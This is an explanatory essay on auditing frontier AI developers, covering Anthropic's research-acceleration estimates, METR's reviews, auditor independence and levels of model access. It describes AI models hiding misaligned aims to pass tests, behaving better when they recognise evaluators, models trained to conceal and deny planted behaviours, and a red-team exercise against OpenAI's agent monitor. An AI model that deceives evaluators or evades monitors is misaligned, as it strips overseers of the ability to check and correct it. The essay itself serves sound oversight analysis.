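Some incentives push estimates upwards. Saying that a model is dangerously capable may impress investors and customers, and a company that wants regulation can use alarming figures to argue for it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and the first concern he gave was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A high estimate of how much AI speeds up research would have helped his case. Judging whether an estimate is biased therefore requires asking what the company gains on that particular question, and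 on research speed its incentives point both ways.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Research speed is also where outsiders have best documented a gap between public and private wording. The worry is that AI will accelerate the development of its successors until safety work and oversight can no longer keep up, so Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July as follows. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

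The public version of the August report said AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed this to investors, saying that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A reader who knew the policy would have concluded that the company was below its threshold.

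METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version put the central estimate just below two, described it as more likely to be too high than too low, and then stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

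The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it is hard to call it false. But that estimate was just under the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides, so the company may well have crossed it. "Not yet" sounds like a settled no and leaves out that uncertainty, which matters most when an estimate is so close to the threshold. The drafters may have wanted to reassure people or to be brief, but the texts alone are not enough to tell which.

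METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low. METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the warning was already due, and readers of the public report would have had little reason to think it was.

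### METR's own figure

METR published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

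Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also reported that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and Brinsa adds that METR thought most of these fitted the data about equally well. A company reporting selectively could have published only 1.1 and defended its method to play down the acceleration, or published only 2.9 to alarm people.

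The estimate also depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. An outsider who tracks only launches would miss part of the acceleration, even if the developer reports carefully on each model it sells.

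METR's result does not prove that the August wording was wrong. It describes October, three months after the period the August report covers, and it compares the pace of improvement with the past, whereas Anthropic was estimating the pace against a world without AI assistance. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would then have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. That is less than a doubling, but the estimate is far too uncertain to establish whether AI doubled the pace. Anthropic's progress may also have been slow for a while before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

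Few people can judge these points, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR, the outside body that checked the company's claim, as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

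Anthropic's wording had changed by early November, when it said in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who had neither worked on METR's assessment nor seen the redacted material, concluded from the public text that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, which may have encouraged plainer language, but three more months of progress could also explain the change.

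Outside experts can also be biased towards low estimates. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's private estimate was closer to METR's eventual finding than these well-informed outsiders' expectations were. Anthropic had better information, but too little of it reached the public.

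### The review of the misalignment section

The August report also covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, points out that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". A company determined to reassure people would not have raised the rating.

The report's rating rests on a chain of claims, including that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support "very unlikely"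 if they are largely independent. However, a model good enough at hiding its aims might have passed the tests in both this generation and the one before, which would undermine both the experience with earlier models and the current tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not an independent review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

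In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text. A review like this can expose weak reasoning much better than selective reporting, because reviewers can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence in the report but have no way to discover a survey, transcript or failed test that the company left out.

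### When outsiders agreed with the company

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings of sabotage risk. In the summer of 2025 the company judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), written with access to both the redacted and unredacted drafts, agreed with that assessment. Anthropic (2025) had also asked METR and an internal stress-testing team to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) accepted a similar rating for Opus 4.6 in March, though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

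In its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An updated review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), took account of corrections that Anthropic planned to make and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

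This record is evidence against the idea that companies routinely hide great dangers behind low ratings. The evidence is weaker because Anthropic invited the reviewer each time, and a company with something to hide would be less willing to do that. The ratings are also coarse. People can agree that a risk is "low" even if they would disagree about a number, and the clearest dispute was over a claim that included a number.

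METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looks beyond Anthropic, assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing further that was important to METR's conclusions. The four companies volunteered, so they are still a selected group, but using a common method makes it harder for any one of them to benefit from choosing its own method.

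### What system cards leave out

Most developers publish less than a full risk report. They usually publish a system card, which describes a model and the tests they ran on it, and normally comes out with the model. Anthropic says its cards analyse only "some dimensions of risk". A card can understate risk even if none of its estimates are too low, because readers may assume that a danger it doesn't mention doesn't exist.

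Comparisons across developers suggest that their self-assessments leave large gaps. Anka Reuel and colleagues, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), studied 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, along with 183 later evaluations, and interviewed developers. The developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental effects had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with bioterrorism.

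Companies sometimes release a model without a system card. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. That may have been a fair description, but the company again decided for itself which models counted as frontier.

Reuel and colleagues also found that anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias, but only the developer can report with authority on where its data came from, what it cost to build or who moderated its content. Developers they interviewed said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

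### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Developers also hold most of the evidence on how chatbots affect their users' mental health. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company described such conversations as extremely rare, but with roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, the first two percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

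OpenAI defined the categories, built the tools to detect them and ran the count on conversations that nobody else could read. It cautioned that, because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably. Suppose an automatic detector flags 0.15% of 800 million users as possibly suicidal. If it catches every real case but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, the true share is about 0.10%, or 800,000 people. If it raises no false alarms but misses half the real cases, the true share is 0.30%, or 2.4 million.

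OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians had helped define the intended behaviour, but OpenAI chose the conversations, built the automatic grader and published the score.

None of this shows that OpenAI's figures are too low. The company chose to publish numbers that were bound to attract criticism, and a detector set to flag doubtful cases would make them too high. To find out whether the figures are too low or too high, an outsider would need a sample of the conversations, including ones the detector had not flagged, and people qualified to judge them.

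## What makes an auditor independent

If OpenAI chose an outside auditor to check its count of users in crisis, paid the fee, picked the conversations and approved the report, readers would have little more reason to trust the result than the company's own count. An auditor's independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who can end the access, who can edit the report, and what social and career ties the auditor has to the company. An auditor may be independent in some of these ways but not in others.

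### Passing one test and failing another

When a vendor of hiring software chooses and pays the firm that audits it for bias, the firm has a reason to be lenient. It keeps this year's fee whatever it finds, but the vendor can give next year's audit to a more agreeable firm. Outside funding solves only part of the problem, because a university team with a government grant still needs the vendor's invitation, and the vendor will tend to invite a team known for mild reports.

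An auditor with no financial interest in the result can still miss problems if the audited company chooses what to show them. For example, they can't find that a hiring system penalises parental leave if the vendor hands over only CVs without career breaks. At AstraZeneca, the business itself identified the projects for closer review. Nothing suggests that staff held back the worst projects, but the auditor would have had trouble finding out if they had.

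US bank supervision shows that auditors can be independent even when the industry they audit funds them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates national banks and charges them fees to fund its work. Its examiners can work inside a large bank for years, but the bank cannot choose them, turn them away or rewrite their findings.

Social ties between an auditor and a company are harder to see than a contract. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. These are correlations, and some factories may have improved between visits, but they are what we would expect if familiarity and payment make auditors more lenient.

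ProPublica's analysis of the COMPAS reoffending score does well on all six questions because the journalists needed nothing from the company that sold the score, but they also couldn't see how the company calculated it. Independence is easiest for auditors with little access, and the debate over embedded evaluators is mostly about how much independence to give up for more access.

### The Gujarat experiment

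The best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit by a private firm, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for only some plants. The board approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

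The sample consisted of 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- Auditors went to plants that the researchers had picked for them at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so no money came directly from the plant.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditor's readings, a procedure known as a back-check.
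- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed closely with the back-checks.

Independent teams also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could tell what the auditors there had missed. Those auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% were. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors missed 52 of every 59 violating plants, or 88%.

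Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The difference also held among audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, so financial incentives changed how the same firms reported, and the new system did not simply attract more honest ones.

Plants under the new system then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the board could penalise a plant or even close it. The board later used the results to reform its audit scheme.

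Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, nobody can say how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only central payment could not count on the same results.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment is most useful as a model for audits like the one of the hiring tool. An impact ratio is a number, like a soot reading, so a second auditor can recompute it from the same records, and many firms can do the work. A regulator could assign auditors to vendors at random, pay them from a levy and back-check a sample. The back-checkers would need applicants' records from employers as well as from the vendor, or they would miss anything omitted from the vendor's files.

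Gujarat's scheme fits frontier AI much less well. No instrument measures the risk that a model will deceive its developer, so back-checking a finding of "low" risk would mostly produce another opinion. Assigning auditors by lottery also requires many competent auditors, and only a few organisations can currently evaluate frontier models. Researchers could detect a pattern of false reports across 473 plants, but half a dozen developers are too few for that. The law also required Gujarat's plants to be audited, and the plants had reason to fear the regulator who read the reports. If a developer admits evaluators voluntarily, an accurate report may embarrass it without forcing it to change anything.

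The finding that does carry over is that ordinary professionals skew their reports when the auditee chooses and pays them, even on something as easy to check as dust from a chimney. They presumably have more room to do this when nobody can check the answer.

### The terms inside Anthropic

In the September 2026 essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluation.

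Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of any customer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Anthropic's money may be a smaller problem than Accenture's use of Claude Code. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, and Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion. Using Claude Code gives Accenture a user's interest in one of Anthropic's main products, which a third-party auditor should not have. That interest could make Accenture stricter, since it needs to know whether the tool is safe, or more lenient, since an alarming finding would worry the clients for whom it uses the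 tool.

Anthropic set out its own test of independence in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under this test, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture arguably depends on Anthropic operationally, at least for programming.

The October announcement introduced a second embedded team, from METR, and listed SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as another evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only within categories of sensitive information it has defined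 in advance. It also decides whether a given passage falls into one of those categories.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). It does accept access and tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in donation commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it.

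The arrangements compare as follows with those in Gujarat and in banking.

| Auditor | Who selects | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random draw | Central pool | The scheme's organisers |
| OCC bank examiner | The regulator | All banks, through fees | The regulator |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
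| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors; AI companies give tokens | Anthropic |

METR has solved most of the payment problem, but Anthropic still chose it and can send it home.

### What the redaction right does

A company's right to redact a report can weaken it even if the company can't change the conclusions. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic supplied internal data over about eleven weeks for METR's November assessment of research speed. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence.

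METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered, but said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

This right to disclose is important because without it, readers could not distinguish a weak case from a strong one whose evidence had been removed. But disclosure only lets readers know that evidence is missing. They cannot judge whether METR interpreted that evidence well, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

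The preset redaction categories protect the auditor less than they seem to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei reserved a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. But nearly everything inside a company is proprietary. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was that the material could help other developers. This is plausible, but it also applies to most of the information needed to judge how fast Anthropic's research is going. Even a company acting in good faith could therefore redact the most important parts of such an assessment.

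Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and they later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic alone decides what is confidential. A referee who could read the full text and had no stake in either organisation could settle disputes over passages without making secrets public.

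Until recently, METR worked on weaker terms. For example, Anthropic held a veto over the October misalignment review, though it did not use it. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to that review before the October announcement and expected different terms in future. An unused veto still matters because reviewers know about it while they write, and the public never hears of the reviews that a company blocks.

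### Arrangements at other developers

OpenAI has let outsiders in for shorter visits. In October 2026 METR published the results of an exercise at OpenAI by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same kind of exercise at Anthropic in the spring. The findings are hard to tone down because the task and the result are clear, but the visitors examine one system and leave without seeing how the company decides to release a model.

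When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also reviewed METR's text before publication. According to Sato, a METR employee, METR removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said the cuts did not affect the conclusions or tone, and considered such a review reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

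For METR's pilot assessment of early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all accepted the same procedure. They let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide what non-public evidence the public report would include. According to METR, the companies had no other editorial control. Under a common procedure, unlike a bilateral deal, a company that demands more deletions than its competitors will stand out. METR lists Amazon as another past partner in pilot risk assessments, and these companies have also given it access and tokens.

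None of these companies had to accept an evaluator. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. Since then, Amodei has cited METR as an example of the evaluators who would make a slowdown verifiable. That is a much greater responsibility, and METR still cannot compel a company to cooperate.

### Can an evaluator with a desk stay independent?

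Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks embedding evaluators in a company is likely to compromise them. He told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

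Some evidence from banking supports this. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to study its supervision, and he found its examiners too deferential to the institutions they oversaw. Unlike METR's staff, those examiners were public servants with legal powers.

The evaluator METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules that apply to accountants.

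Gyges also examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation from which METR emerged. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof of one.

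The ties are real, and METR itself has disclosed the most important of them. The chain of donations is a weaker part of this case, since money that passes through several hands gives Anthropic little direct control over METR. Free tokens are mixed evidence, because those METR spends on testing a company's model are a form of access, while those it uses for its own research and engineering save it money.

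Gyges is partly right about staffing. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR cannot watch everything. But auditors always work from samples, and six people can check a few specific claims thoroughly. Chiodo's stricter standard is that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit a role it does not understand. By that standard, six people are far too few to audit a whole company.

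Defenders of embedding reply that outsiders who keep their distance learn too little. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so someone has to examine it on the public's behalf. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". An auditor cannot learn from documents which test an engineer quietly abandoned. Auditors who need to talk to staff for months will inevitably get to know them.

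METR publicly faulted Anthropic's February report and questioned the August one, so close ties to a company evidently do not prevent an auditor from criticizing it. It is harder to tell whether those ties soften the criticism, because nobody knows what an auditor without them would have written with the same access.

Embedding evaluators in a company may distort their evidence as well as their judgment. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator using company equipment may also appear to be an employee, and so see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Testing through ordinary customer accounts as well would be a simple precaution.

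Gyges's most convincing objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR knows this. Bank examiners may also become friendly with the staff they examine, but the bank cannot remove them for writing a harsh report. The critics make a stronger case that the company should not control auditors' access than that outside auditors should not work inside the company.

### Comparing the remedies

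Pooled fees would break the direct link between an auditor's income and a developer's approval. Each developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing power, and the fund would pay the auditors. But if developers still chose their own auditors, lenient firms would continue to win the most work. If developers jointly ran the fund, they could cut off a strict auditor's funding. Government funding avoids both problems but exposes auditors to political pressure and budget cuts.

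**Assignment by a regulator** prevents a company from choosing its own auditor and, if the regulator also controls dismissal, addresses the company's threat to end the auditor's access. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, random assignment could send a biosecurity group to examine a company's cyber defences, so the regulator would need to match skills to tasks. It could let a developer object to an auditor who works for a competitor, but not to one with a reputation for harsh reports. Such schemes meet resistance. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to the securities they rated, but Congress reduced this to a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

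**Cooling-off periods** delay evaluators' moves to the companies they assess. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic next year has a reason to be lenient with the company now, and a cooling-off period weakens that incentive, though not the influence of friendships. US law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they recently examined until one year after they leave the regulator. The same rule for AI evaluators would burden the public little, but it would make recruitment harder for evaluation organisations, which hire from a small pool of people for whom frontier developers are the obvious next employer. The rule would also need to cover people who move from developers to evaluators, so that they do not assess their own work or a company whose shares they still hold.

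**Disclosure of ties** costs the least, and METR already does some of it, but it is weak on its own. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Readers of an audit would also struggle to judge how much to adjust its conclusions on learning that the auditor shares an office building with the company's staff. Disclosure is most useful to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator deciding which auditor to assign.

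**A body that audits the auditors** could catch problems that the other remedies miss. Financial auditing has had one since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The act followed the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees as well as audit fees. In AI, *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommended formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them. Gyges proposes the more modest step of having METR hire an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts of interest publicly.

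An oversight body for AI could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, and read the unredacted files behind conclusions that nobody can test directly. It could also settle disputes over redactions. It would need agreed methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. The body would also need to be independent, which an industry association could hardly be. A public authority that answers to a legislature would be better suited to make the final check.

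The most urgent remedy depends on the audit. For hiring tools, where competent auditors are plentiful and the results are numbers, the combination from Gujarat has the best evidence. For frontier developers, changing who pays would help Accenture but do little for METR. METR would gain more from a rule that prevents a company from ending an evaluation early or making the final decision on redactions.

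Anthropic also plans to host several evaluators from different organisations, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This would reduce the influence of any one team that favours the company, provided that the teams write separate reports and the company does not choose all of them. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

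## How much an auditor needs to see

Even an auditor whom no company can dismiss or censor will reach weak conclusions from weak evidence. Developers and auditors disagree about how much evidence is enough, mostly over access to the model itself. But documents, records, conversations with staff and enough time to do the work can be just as important.

### Kinds of access

Suppose the hiring vendor rebuilds its tool on a language model. With **black-box access**, an auditor can submit CVs and read the scores, but can't see how the model produces them. **Gray-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to other answers. **White-box access** lets the auditor train the model further and examine everything inside it, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a CV). Casper, Kolt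 and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add **outside-the-box access**, which is information from documents, logs and staff about how the developer built and uses the system.

| Access | A conclusion it can support | A conclusion it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | In our tests, women's CVs scored lower than otherwise identical men's CVs. | No CV will ever trigger unfair treatment. |
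| Gray-box | The model was close to undecided about many of the women it rejected. | The model has no bias that our tests failed to trigger. |
| White-box | The model's activations reveal an applicant's sex even when the CV does not state it. | Employers follow the scores. |
| Documents | The vendor's rules require a bias test before each release. | Staff ran the test. |
| Logs | The vendor released version 4 two days before its bias test finished. | The vendor ran no tests outside the logged system. |
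| Staff | The engineers did not know who could delay a release. | The software treats men and women alike. |

Researchers define white-box and gray-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count the ability to retrain a model as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts the simpler forms of retraining as gray-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do.

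### The case against black-box audits

While lobbying the European Union on its draft AI law in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated and argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models and would benefit from deeper access.

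Their first argument is that nobody can try every input. If the hiring tool marked down any CV that mentioned one particular women's college, an auditor would find out only if the test happened to include that college. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding such rare failures. They also don't show which part of a system is responsible for a result. If the vendor had added a filter to correct biased scores from the model, the auditor would see only the combined result and couldn't tell how much depended on the filter.

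Black-box results can also mislead. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently and look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. It can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Black-box tests can only add more examples of the chatbot flattering users or not doing so. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the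 tools for reading activations are still imperfect.

Outside-the-box information helps auditors decide where to look and find the causes of problems. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

The paper surveys techniques and makes a good case that an auditor with deeper access can do more. It does not compare completed audits or measure how many more problems such an auditor would find.

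### What later work found

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. It argues that such access provides evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's internal design, is easy to repeat and carries less risk than deeper access. This argument does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools in *AuditBench*, a project based largely at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models. It did best with black-box tools, while tools for examining the models' internals helped with only some models. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use.

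This complicates the case against black-box audits, but it may reflect current tools and the agent's skill more than what a model's internals could reveal. The behaviours were also planted, and a naturally occurring problem might be easier or harder to find.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied how far each of these resources can replace another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. They then compared the auditors' verdicts with the known truth.

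For fairness, they built 1,650 simple classifiers and had the auditors estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger auditing networks, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs alone, so an auditor can estimate it without deeper access. The same applies to the original hiring example, where doubling the number of applicants would have made an inconclusive gap statistically significant, so Google had a point about this kind of question.

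Deeper access was much more useful for catching a dishonest developer. In this experiment, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. With full access, they scored roughly 0.7 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Black-box results are certain to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the answers come from the real system, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the match as guaranteed. A developer that hosts the test controls what the auditor receives, and a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

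Goyal and colleagues also tested whether auditors could tell when four large language models were lying. A detector trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal access (0.90). Access to further layers added almost nothing for most of the models. But even with full access and the most data, scores fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor whose detector finds no lies therefore still knows little about whether the model tells kinds of lies the detector was not trained on.

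The exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to frontier models, because the classifiers had only five inputs each and real auditors don't have the right answers to train on. Still, the results suggest that auditors with enough data need deep access most for finding out whether someone is hiding something, and least for measuring what a system does on average.

### Access in practice

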